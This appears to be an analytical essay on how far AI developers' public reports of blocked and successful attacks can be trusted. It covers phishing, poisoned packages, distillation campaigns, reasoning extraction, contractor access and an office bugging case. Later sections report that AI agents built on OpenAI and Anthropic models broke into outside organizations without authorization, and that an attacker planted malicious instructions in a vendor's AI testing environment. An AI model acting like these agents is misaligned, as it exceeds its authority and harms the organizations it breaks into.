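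A developer's silence is just as hard to interpret. When a drug study doesn't mention a side effect, readers often can't tell whether no patient had it or the researchers didn't report it. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* dealt with this by counting only studies that reported on the side effect in question. Likewise, a year in which a developer publishes nothing shouldn't be counted as a year without attacks.

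### Attackers who try another way

Attackers can react to a block by switching methods. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models this as a game in rounds. The defender chooses which of several possible attacks to guard against, without knowing exactly how much each one would cost the attacker. The attacker knows these costs and uses the cheapest unguarded method if it is profitable. The defender then closes that gap, and the attacker moves on to the next.

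British banks went through several such rounds. When they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops declined. But criminals cloned British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud on purchases made without the physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast. Anyone who looked only at shop fraud would have thought the new system was a complete success.

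Böhme and Moore conclude that it can be rational to leave some gaps open until attackers reveal which ones matter. In one version of their model, a defender who can add protection later starts with 9 defenses instead of 12. Attacks succeed in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. This result depends on the defender being able to absorb the losses. In the model, each successful attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. An AI developer can't absorb the theft of its model weights in the same way, because it can't make them secret again.

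Recent intrusions are consistent with attackers moving away from email. Mandiant found that 11% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with voice phishing, in which attackers talk to their victims. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* puts email phishing at 6% and notes that callers target help desks to get around login controls. Better mail filters may have pushed attackers toward the telephone, though these figures can't prove it.

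Attackers may also use the same method more heavily. After the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft's systems, the company reported that some of the group's activity, including password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts), grew roughly tenfold between January and February 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*. Because the breach had succeeded, the case isn't a pure example of a response to a block, but it shows that discovery doesn't necessarily make a state group give up.

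The small-sample calculation is even less informative when attackers change methods. Ten failed emails give an upper bound on the success rate of similar emails, but that bound does not apply if the eleventh attempt is a phone call or a bribe.

### Good news about the defense, bad news about the threat

A report of a blocked attack is also evidence that someone was trying to get in. A reader can reasonably trust the defense more after reading it while also thinking the developer is more likely to be breached than they had assumed.

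Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a developer blocks 95% of serious attempts or only 50%, and expects two attempts in the coming year. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 42%. Leaving selection aside, learning that the developer has blocked an attack raises the probability of the 95% block rate from 50% to 66%. But the reader also infers that a determined group is interested, and now expects five attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 48%.

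How much readers should revise the number of attempts they expect depends on what they already knew. Few people who follow AI security would be surprised that foreign spies are interested in OpenAI, so the report changes their estimate of the threat very little. A first report of a state-backed attack on a small startup could change it a lot.

People seem to notice that a failure was avoided more readily than that it nearly happened. Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* describes an experiment in which students and NASA staff and contractors judged a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager with the narrow escape about as well as the successful one. An attack that a mail filter stops at the first attempt is not necessarily a narrow escape, but if the last of several controls stopped it, readers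 who hear only that it failed could overlook how close it came to succeeding.

### What would make a report more convincing

If developers promised in advance to publish every attack, whatever the result, their reports would regain most of the evidential value lost through selective disclosure. Of the two developers that each faced 20 attacks, the one that blocks 95% would typically report 19 blocks and one intrusion, and the one that blocks 50% would typically report ten of each. Each attack would be 1.9 times as likely to produce a reported block at the stronger developer (0.95 ÷ 0.50) and ten times as likely to produce a reported intrusion at the weaker one (0.50 ÷ 0.05).

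A record of 19 blocks and one intrusion multiplies the odds by 1.9 nineteen times and divides them by ten once, so an outsider who started at 1 to 1 would end at about 20,000 to 1 in favor of the stronger developer. When the developers published only blocks, the same attacks left the odds unchanged. The stronger developer therefore benefits from publishing the complete record, even though it includes an intrusion.

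The odds would be far lower if the attacks were not independent. If the 20 attacks were four campaigns of five near-identical emails each, and the developer stopped all four, the odds would be 13 to 1. A useful report would therefore group related attempts and describe their difficulty.

Even a developer that promises to report every attack also can't report the ones it failed to notice. Suppose the weaker developer notices all ten attacks it blocked but only one of the ten that got through. If it publishes those eleven as promised, it will appear to have blocked 91% of attacks, when it actually blocked half. An outsider who took this record at face value would wrongly put the odds at about 60 to 1 that it came from the stronger developer.

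A promise to publish every attack is also less informative if it allows exceptions. Scientists make a similar promise when they preregister a study by publishing their plan before collecting data. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that this does not make a test's severity easier to judge if researchers may deviate from the plan. It also notes that, on Mayo's account, someone has to audit the whole testing process, including the parts that researchers left out of their report. A developer that promises to publish every attack "where appropriate" can still choose which attacks to publish, and outsiders would need an auditor with access to its incident records to know how it chose.

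Even if a developer hasn't promised to disclose attacks whether or not they succeed, an outside company can limit its choice of which ones to reveal. Proofpoint described the campaign against OpenAI's staff before the public knew its outcome, so OpenAI didn't pick this attack from a private list of those it had blocked. It is therefore reasonable to use something close to the likelihood ratio for a single attack, though that ratio is small for malware this familiar. If the emails had worked, OpenAI could still have said nothing, and outsiders wouldn't have known which company to ask because Proofpoint hadn't named the target.

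Specific details can make a blocked attack a harder test of a defense. Suppose a developer runs the blocked malware on an isolated company laptop and finds that three further controls would each have stopped it. If each control independently has a 90% chance of working in a strong defense and a 50% chance in a weak one, the three results have a combined likelihood ratio of 5.8. Together with the original block's ratio of 1.1, they raise an outsider's belief that the defense is strong from 50% to 87%. This calculation holds only if the developer would also have published the results had the controls failed.

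Close study of a single case has limits even when nobody hides anything. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organizations learn from rare events and concluded that the organizations' methods can yield insights but don't guarantee valid knowledge. Details about one attack can show how several controls dealt with it, but outsiders also need to know the number of attempts to estimate how often a defense fails. A test can supply that number if the testers record every attack they launch.

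## Other blocked attacks that AI developers have reported

Since the SweetSpecter emails of 2024, developers have reported several other attacks on themselves, but few resemble that case. Most involve poisoned software packages that ran on a developer's machines, or competitors that copied a model by collecting millions of its answers. In several of these attacks, the attackers got part of what they wanted, so at best only the others were blocked.

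### Attempts through staff, accounts and partners

Developers hardly ever report attempted attacks on their employees. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in 2025 Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracks. But a phishing email to a Google DeepMind engineer might not count as an attack on a model, and Google doesn't say how many such emails its staff received.

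The most persistent attempt a developer has described was a criminal's search for an unreleased model, which Anthropic reported in September 2026 under the code name GTG-50020. The Russian-speaking attacker had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, then turned to the AI industry. The attacker planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment and used them to extract the credentials it held, including keys for paid access to several companies' models. The attacker then used similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release version of Claude. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed and the attacker never compromised Anthropic's systems.

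Anthropic doesn't say what stopped the attacker. The targeted companies may have had no access to the unreleased model, in which case the attempt didn't test any of Anthropic's controls. Or the stolen keys may have worked only for released models, which would be a useful control. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the thirty companies the attacker broke into. These details matter because outside testers and suppliers sometimes get early access to a model, and the developer doesn't run their security.

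Anthropic was probably able to follow the attempt because the attacker used Claude to carry it out. It would have seen much less if the attacker had used another company's model.

Criminals also steal customers' access to models. One member of a group connected to the extortion gang ShinyHunters used a victim's AI key for roughly three weeks, and a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took these keys from its customers, not from Anthropic. But the activity ran through Anthropic's service, so these periods are a rough measure of how long Anthropic or the keys' owners took to stop it, unless investigators deliberately let it continue.

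### Software packages that carried malware

Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made components that they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). An attacker who takes over a popular package can run code on the machines of everyone who installs the next version, without having to deceive anyone at the companies that use it. In spring 2026, two such attacks reached OpenAI within six weeks, and one of them also hit the French developer Mistral AI.

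The earlier attack used Axios, a library for sending web requests. Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The attackers hijacked a maintainer's npm account and published two versions of the library that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069 (The Hacker News, 2026).

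On 31 March, an automated process that prepares OpenAI's Mac apps for release downloaded and ran one of the poisoned versions. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the process had access to the certificate the company uses to sign ChatGPT and other Mac programs. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made malware look like genuine OpenAI software.

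OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, mainly because of the timing and order of steps in the process. It doesn't claim to have chosen that order and timing for security, so the outcome looks more like luck than the result of a control. The process also lacked two settings that could have kept the malware out. It identified an outside component by a label that can later point to different code, instead of specifying one exact version, and it had no minimum waiting period before accepting a newly published package. OpenAI called this a misconfiguration, fixed it and replaced the certificate as a precaution.

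OpenAI then sped up the introduction of such controls across the company, but had not finished by 11 May. That day, a criminal group called TeamPCP began spreading malware known as Mini Shai-Hulud through TanStack, a collection of free components for building user interfaces. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that neither computer had yet received the new settings, which would have prevented the download. The malware got into some of the internal code repositories the two employees could open, and sent out what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, this time for Windows and iPhones as well as Macs, and OpenAI had to replace them all.

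This attack reached the last stage of the kill chain, since data left the company. The harm was limited partly because the malware reached only code those two employees could open, and partly because OpenAI isolated the affected systems and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials. TeamPCP was collecting credentials from many victims at once, and an attacker interested only in OpenAI might have used them sooner.

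These two notices reveal more about OpenAI's defenses than its report on the SweetSpecter emails does, because OpenAI explained which controls were missing and, in May, what those controls would have done. OpenAI also had a practical reason to publish the notices, because users needed to know why its older Mac apps were about to stop receiving updates and might stop working.

Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) connects the incident to one developer's infected device. The attackers published malicious versions of Mistral's own packages, which customers use to connect their software to its models. The npm versions did nothing because the attackers' code called a file that didn't exist, so their failure is not evidence about Mistral's security. The PyPI version worked, and on Linux machines it collected credentials as soon as a program loaded it.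 GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) notes that the upload bypassed Mistral's normal release process. The malicious versions stayed online for about three hours, so even a one-day waiting period before installing new versions would have protected customers.

Mistral wrote in its advisory that the attack had "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", but it confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a code management system, which the advisory doesn't mention. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports this along with TeamPCP's offer to sell 450 repositories, allegedly including code for training models, for about $25,000. Mistral said that the affected data was not part of its core code. There was no public evidence that the files were genuine when Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI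 Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* appeared. If they were genuine, the advisory omitted what may have been the most serious loss.

The campaign also reached Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, which confirmed a breach of about 3,800 internal repositories, according to Notebookcheck (2026). Google reported in May 2026 that TeamPCP had begun targeting AI environments and software dependencies as a way into companies, so AI developers may have been partly deliberate targets.

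### Mass copying of model answers

Distillation only requires asking a model questions and saving the answers, so the copier doesn't have to break in. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass for those of busy customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the firms went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests.

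In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven firms and gave figures for five of them.

| Firm | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
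| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. The firms did not necessarily copy twelve times as much, because the figures cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at recognizing copying. But DeepSeek and Moonshot were evidently still copying Claude months after Anthropic had exposed them.

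Whether Anthropic thwarted a campaign that had already collected 16 million exchanges depends on how many the copiers needed, because they keep every answer they have saved. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the firms in its September report collected. It also says Alibaba used the material in training its Qwen models. By Anthropic's account, then, the copying worked. Anthropic didn't claim in February that the copying had failed. It wrote that it had "identified" the campaigns, and acknowledged that when it bans one account, a new one takes its place.

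Banning a company that is copying a model can still protect the next model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so a complete ban just before the release would have hindered its copying at least somewhat. A partial ban achieves less because the company can switch to its remaining accounts. Alibaba had two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one pool, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other.

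Developers can also make the answers less useful to copiers. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning is especially valuable for training another model, so Google and Anthropic usually give customers only a summary. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, though the copier may have kept the ordinary answers.

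Anthropic was less successful against a firm that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the firm then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. It needed only one that worked, and even a 99% failure rate would have left it with about 120.

The best evidence of a working control comes from Anthropic, which says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to copying an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

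OpenAI has published less about copying, and some of what is known came from others. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they suspected of links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface, and alerted OpenAI, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defenses, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. Mahmood (2026), in written testimony to the same committee, notes that xAI has made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

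Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it identified the firms from internet addresses and account data, and that unnamed industry partners confirmed some of its findings. None of the three firms accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story. People also disagree about what counts as an attack. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, since AI companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic also had a political reason to publish, and used its February post to argue for American export controls on chips.

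### How developers word their reports

*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have* (WDBO, 2026), an Associated Press story about Anthropic's September report, reports that the company blocked each of the malicious activities it identified. A company can truthfully say this no matter how many activities it misses, because the claim covers only those it identified.

The sentence is the AP's paraphrase, and Anthropic used the looser word "disrupted". Anthropic said it chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they aren't a representative sample of what it found. One investigation, into a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, began with a tip from an outside research group.

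"Blocked" is too strong a word for some of the biological research in Anthropic's report. One user took about an hour to draft a grant application on the group of viruses that includes smallpox, and Claude helped because the research also had legitimate uses. In two other cases, Anthropic's biological safety filter, which was designed to stop novices from making known weapons, did little to hinder work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic later banned those users for getting around its regional restrictions. The report explains all this, but someone who read only the headline would assume that a safeguard had stopped the research.

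OpenAI's package notices contain a different kind of overstatement. OpenAI answered "No" both times to the question of whether the attack had compromised its products or user data, then said it had found no evidence of this. Finding no evidence is a weaker claim than "No", and its value depends on how complete the company's logs were and how hard the investigators looked. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm each time, which makes a careless search less likely, but it didn't publish the firm's findings.

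Google says it "lowered the risk of this particular attack" on Gemini's reasoning. The claim is modest, but Google gives no figure, so it could mean anything from blocking the attack almost completely to slightly hindering it.

### Who noticed, and what is missing

An attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, also belongs here, although the intruder got inside. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

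The table applies the five questions to ten cases.

| Case | Attacker and effort | Where it stopped | Who noticed | How it became public | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SweetSpecter emails, May 2024 | Suspected China-based group; a few emails with old malware | At the mail filter, for corporate addresses | An outsider, who tipped off OpenAI | Proofpoint's brief the same month; OpenAI's report five months later | The emails and malware, but not that they failed |
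| OpenAI: copying, autumn 2024 | People with suspected links to DeepSeek | After they had extracted a large amount of data | Microsoft | Anonymous sources, January 2025 | Very little |
| Google: copying of Gemini's reasoning | Unnamed; over 100,000 prompts | During the copying | Google | Own report, February 2026 | Very little |
| Anthropic: copying by three firms | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax; about 24,000 accounts | After over 16 million exchanges | Anthropic | Own post, February 2026 | Very little; unnamed partners confirmed parts |
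| OpenAI: Axios package, March 2026 | North Korean group; aimed at all users of the package | After the malware ran, probably before it took the certificate | Not stated | Own notice after ten days | The package, but not what happened to the certificate |
| OpenAI: TanStack package, May 2026 | TeamPCP; many victims at once | After the theft of some credentials | Not stated | Own notice after two days | The malware, but not how much it took |
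| Mistral: TanStack package, May 2026 | TeamPCP; many victims at once | After malicious packages went online | Not stated | Own advisory within a day | The packages, but not the alleged code theft |
| Hugging Face: intrusion, July 2026 | An AI agent running on OpenAI's models | After it reached some datasets and credentials | Hugging Face | Own disclosure within days | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible |
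| Anthropic: search for an unreleased Claude | A criminal; about thirty companies in four days | Before reaching the model; control not stated | Apparently Anthropic | Own report, September 2026 | The attacker's internet addresses |
| Anthropic: copying by seven firms | Alibaba and six others; thousands of accounts | After about 190 million exchanges | Anthropic | Own report, September 2026 | Very little |

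Outsiders alerted the developer in two of the ten cases, both at OpenAI. In the three package cases, the developers don't say who alerted them, but outside researchers were already warning about the malware. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages may have exposed GitHub* reported that Microsoft posted about Mistral's PyPI package on a Monday. Mistral's advisory is dated the next day.

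In the remaining five cases, the developer itself seems to have noticed the attack. In four of them, the attacker was using the developer's own product, where the developer can see every request. Only Hugging Face clearly reported catching an intruder inside its own systems, and it caught the intruder after they had reached data. The ten cases therefore provide very little evidence that AI developers are good at spotting intruders moving quietly through their networks.

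They also contain no attack that a developer says it stopped with the controls closest to the weights, such as approval by a second employee or limits on outgoing data. The public therefore has no record of how these controls perform against real attackers. Perhaps no intruder reached these controls, or developers keep such cases secret, or nobody noticed.

None of the attacks clearly belongs to the top two of RAND's five tiers. The SweetSpecter emails were cheap, and the search for an unreleased Claude seems to have been cheap too. The North Korean group may be capable of far more, but it poisoned a package that many companies use, so this was an untargeted OC2 attack on RAND's scale. The copying campaigns needed more money and staff, but not the skill to break into a guarded network.

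No developer in the table describes a bribed or blackmailed employee, a break-in at an office or data center, or tampered hardware, all of which could be used to steal weights. The closest companies usually come is reporting job applicants with false identities. The table is incomplete, and Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or xAI may have published other cases. A developer that caught an employee selling secrets would also have good reasons to deal with it privately.

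## Intrusions that succeeded and how they became public

OpenAI took about five months to tell the public about the phishing emails its filter had stopped. It never volunteered news of an earlier, more serious intrusion in early 2023, when a hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology and took details of its AI's design. The public learned of this on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous sources.

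### OpenAI's discussion forum

According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. That is somewhat reassuring about the model weights, though the hacker may never have tried to reach them. It is less reassuring about training methods, because employees explain these to each other in such forums.

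OpenAI's executives told the whole staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) reports that they didn't tell law enforcement either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known connection to a foreign government and so saw no threat to national security.

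Both reasons concern who the breach had harmed. Someone judging OpenAI's defenses would care more about how the hacker got in, and the second reason makes those defenses look worse. A private individual has far less money and time than an intelligence service, so a successful attack by one is stronger evidence of weak defenses. This applies mainly to the forum and systems with similar protection, since the weights were presumably better guarded. The executives may also have been wrong about the hacker. OpenAI didn't ask the FBI, which investigates attacks on many companies and might have recognized this one.

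Some employees took the breach more seriously. They feared that state-sponsored hackers could exploit the same kind of weakness, and they questioned whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect its technology. One of them, the technical program manager Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo about these concerns. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, and he has linked the firing to his warnings. OpenAI denies the link and disputes his description of its security. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a press report that the company fired him over an alleged leak to journalists.

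This disagreement may help explain why the story came out. When management plays down a breach, some employees have a reason to talk to a newspaper, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to leak that a mail filter blocked an attack.

During the fifteen months between the staff meeting and the Times article, OpenAI did publish good news about its handling of hostile groups. In May 2024 it announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models. Its report on the SweetSpecter emails followed in October.

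OpenAI could reasonably argue that the two events called for different treatment. The phishing report warned other organizations about a group that was also attacking governments, and Proofpoint had already published most of the story. The forum breach did not require customers to change passwords or update software. But other AI developers, which presumably run similar forums, might have benefited from knowing how the hacker got in. When news of the breach broke, OpenAI told Jackson that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". That leaves open who first noticed the hacker and how long the hacker had been reading the forum.

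### Outsiders using Anthropic's restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) notes that the company restricted access because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

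The Next Web reported that the group collects information about unreleased AI models and that its members proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Bloomberg's source said they had not used the model for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor and had no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems. This wording suggests that Anthropic had learned of the access from outside.

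In August, Anthropic gave its own account of what may be the same event, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models for things outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks.

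The dates fit Bloomberg's story, which appeared about two weeks after the announcement. Some details fit less well, since the press described one contractor's credentials and Anthropic described a flaw that several contractors had used. If these were two separate events, unauthorized people accessed the restricted model twice within weeks of its launch.

Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. That response was fast, and the 90-minute figure alone would look excellent in an announcement, but it doesn't measure detection. The access had gone on for weeks and ended because someone outside the company reported it.

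The case is also a reason to give less weight to Anthropic's September report about the criminal who failed to reach a pre-release version of Claude. The forum group succeeded much more easily because one member worked for a contractor. RAND treats insiders as fairly strong attackers, so an insider's success isn't proof of unusually poor security. But a reader who knew only about the criminal would think Anthropic's restricted models were harder to reach than they had been that spring.

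### Source code released by accident

In spring 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through its own mistake rather than an intrusion. The leak did not include model weights, because Claude Code is software that sends requests to the model. According to CPO Magazine, Anthropic assured users that it had exposed no credentials or sensitive information. The magazine counts the leak among several recent security problems at the company and notes that competitors could now study the code and build their own versions, as people on GitHub were already doing.

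The five questions only partly apply to an accident. There was no attacker to rate, and no control stopped the release. Anthropic couldn't have kept the leak quiet, because other people had the code. It probably wouldn't have chosen that moment for the news, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies can seldom time the news of a leak to suit themselves, as they can with a report about a blocked attack.

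An accident like this is evidence about a company's release procedures, which the usual announcements of blocked attacks don't cover. Foreign intelligence services could copy the code as easily as any programmer, without revealing their interest in it.

### The recording device in an OpenAI conference room

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about 28 September. On 9 October, federal authorities arrested an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a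 device to intercept conversations.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the evidence in the complaint. Office cameras had recorded the engineer near the conference room about half a dozen times in September, though the engineer had no authority to use the room. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one after finding the device. That camera filmed the engineer coming in and checking behind the television. A bag the engineer left in another room contained a second recorder.

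These are allegations, and the complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since alleged that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets the engineer's wife and son used to leave the country. If prosecutors are right, this is the closest thing on the public record to a state-backed insider at an AI developer. The operation may not have been difficult, since whoever planted the recorder, which OpenAI called "sophisticated", relied on toilet paper and an unlocked or poorly controlled room.

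OpenAI's staff deserve credit for finding the device after about two days, since spies in computer networks often stay hidden for months. Still, the attack was not fully blocked, and even two days of audio could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign state, because meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but that statement does not cover confidential conversations, which were apparently the target.

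The public heard about the case on 13 October, when a court unsealed the complaint and the Justice Department announced the arrest. The complaint didn't name the company, but OpenAI confirmed its role in a statement and credited its own models with helping to trace the device. OpenAI gave up much of its control over the story by going to the FBI, because prosecutors decide what goes into a complaint. The defendant can also contest the complaint in court, a kind of examination that no developer's own report about a blocked attack gets.

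The Financial Times published an article about espionage against technology companies six weeks later, on 24 November. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes it and lists the OpenAI device among the cases that drew Silicon Valley's attention to the subject. According to the newspaper, OpenAI has hired from the CIA, closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in areas with different access rules. Unless OpenAI introduced those rules afterwards, they evidently didn't keep an unauthorized person out of an executive conference room. The later visit that the new camera filmed is weaker evidence of a lapse, because OpenAI may have left the room accessible to see who came back.

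### Events that nobody had noticed

These events all became known because somebody noticed them at the time or soon after, but a company may find others only by searching its records. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had detected them at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* (2026).

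The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, then asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these three were the only ones. Anthropic (2026) found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It found those records in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than before, and found no further cases of similar severity.

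Anthropic's models were the intruders in these cases, so the cases don't measure how well the company keeps attackers out. They do show that a claim to have found nothing depends heavily on the search. A developer that has never searched its old network logs for a particular kind of intrusion can truthfully say it knows of none. Anthropic had a written record of what its models did, which human spies try not to leave, yet it started looking only after another company's disclosure and found the fourth case only while preparing for an outside review.

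### Do developers publish only their victories?

The table puts the five questions to the four cases in which outsiders or an insider obtained something, or may have done so.

| Case | Attacker and effort | Where it stopped | Who noticed | How it became public | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: discussion forum, early 2023 | Unknown; executives believed a private individual | After the theft of design details | Not public | Anonymous sources, 15 months after the staff meeting | Very little |
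| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A private online group with a contractor's credentials | After about two weeks of use | Apparently outsiders | Bloomberg, with help from the group itself | Journalists saw the access demonstrated |
| Anthropic: Claude Code, spring 2026 | None; an accident | Nothing stopped it | Unclear | The code was already circulating | The code |
| OpenAI: recording device, September 2026 | An engineer, according to prosecutors | After about two days in the room | OpenAI | Criminal complaint, 13 days after discovery | Court documents |

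In four of the eight known cases, the company was the first to disclose the intrusion: the three software package cases of 2026 and the intrusion at Hugging Face. In each, the company published its own notice within about ten days. In the four cases already described, the developer's own announcement was not the first public account. Those four fit the suspicion that companies publish the attacks they defeat and keep quiet about the ones that succeed, but the other four show that this is wrong as a general statement about AI developers.

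In all four of those cases, however, people outside the company needed to know. Users of OpenAI's apps had to update them, Mistral's customers might have installed malware, and Hugging Face hosts other people's models and data. In the three package cases, security researchers were also discussing the malware publicly, so staying silent would have been risky as well as unfair to customers. Legal duties to report may have added to the pressure to disclose.

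OpenAI's executives had effectively stated this rule in 2023, when they kept the forum breach quiet because it involved no information about customers or partners. They would have published both package notices in 2026 under the same rule, so the notices don't prove that OpenAI has become more open about thefts that harm only itself. Mistral's conduct also fits the rule. It promptly warned customers about the packages, but the alleged theft of its internal code became public through the criminals trying to sell it.

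A better test would be a theft of research secrets that harmed no customer and that no outsider knew about. The forum breach is the only clear example among the eight, and OpenAI didn't publish it. The recording device comes close, because OpenAI could have fired the engineer and said nothing. Instead it called the FBI, which it had not done after the forum breach in 2023. Its practice may have changed. In August 2025 it hired a head of corporate security who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. But calling the FBI was an easier decision than it would have been with an unknown hacker, because finding the device was partly a success for OpenAI and the suspect was an identifiable employee.

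Anthropic's August report is evidence that developers don't disclose failures only when forced to. The company apparently volunteered that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on the traffic of roughly 50,000 contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. This was easier to publish than a theft, because the gap was a weakness rather than an intrusion and Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also admitted that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". But the report was still selective, since Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' behavior, according to a review that a Claude model wrote and Anthropic published alongside the report.

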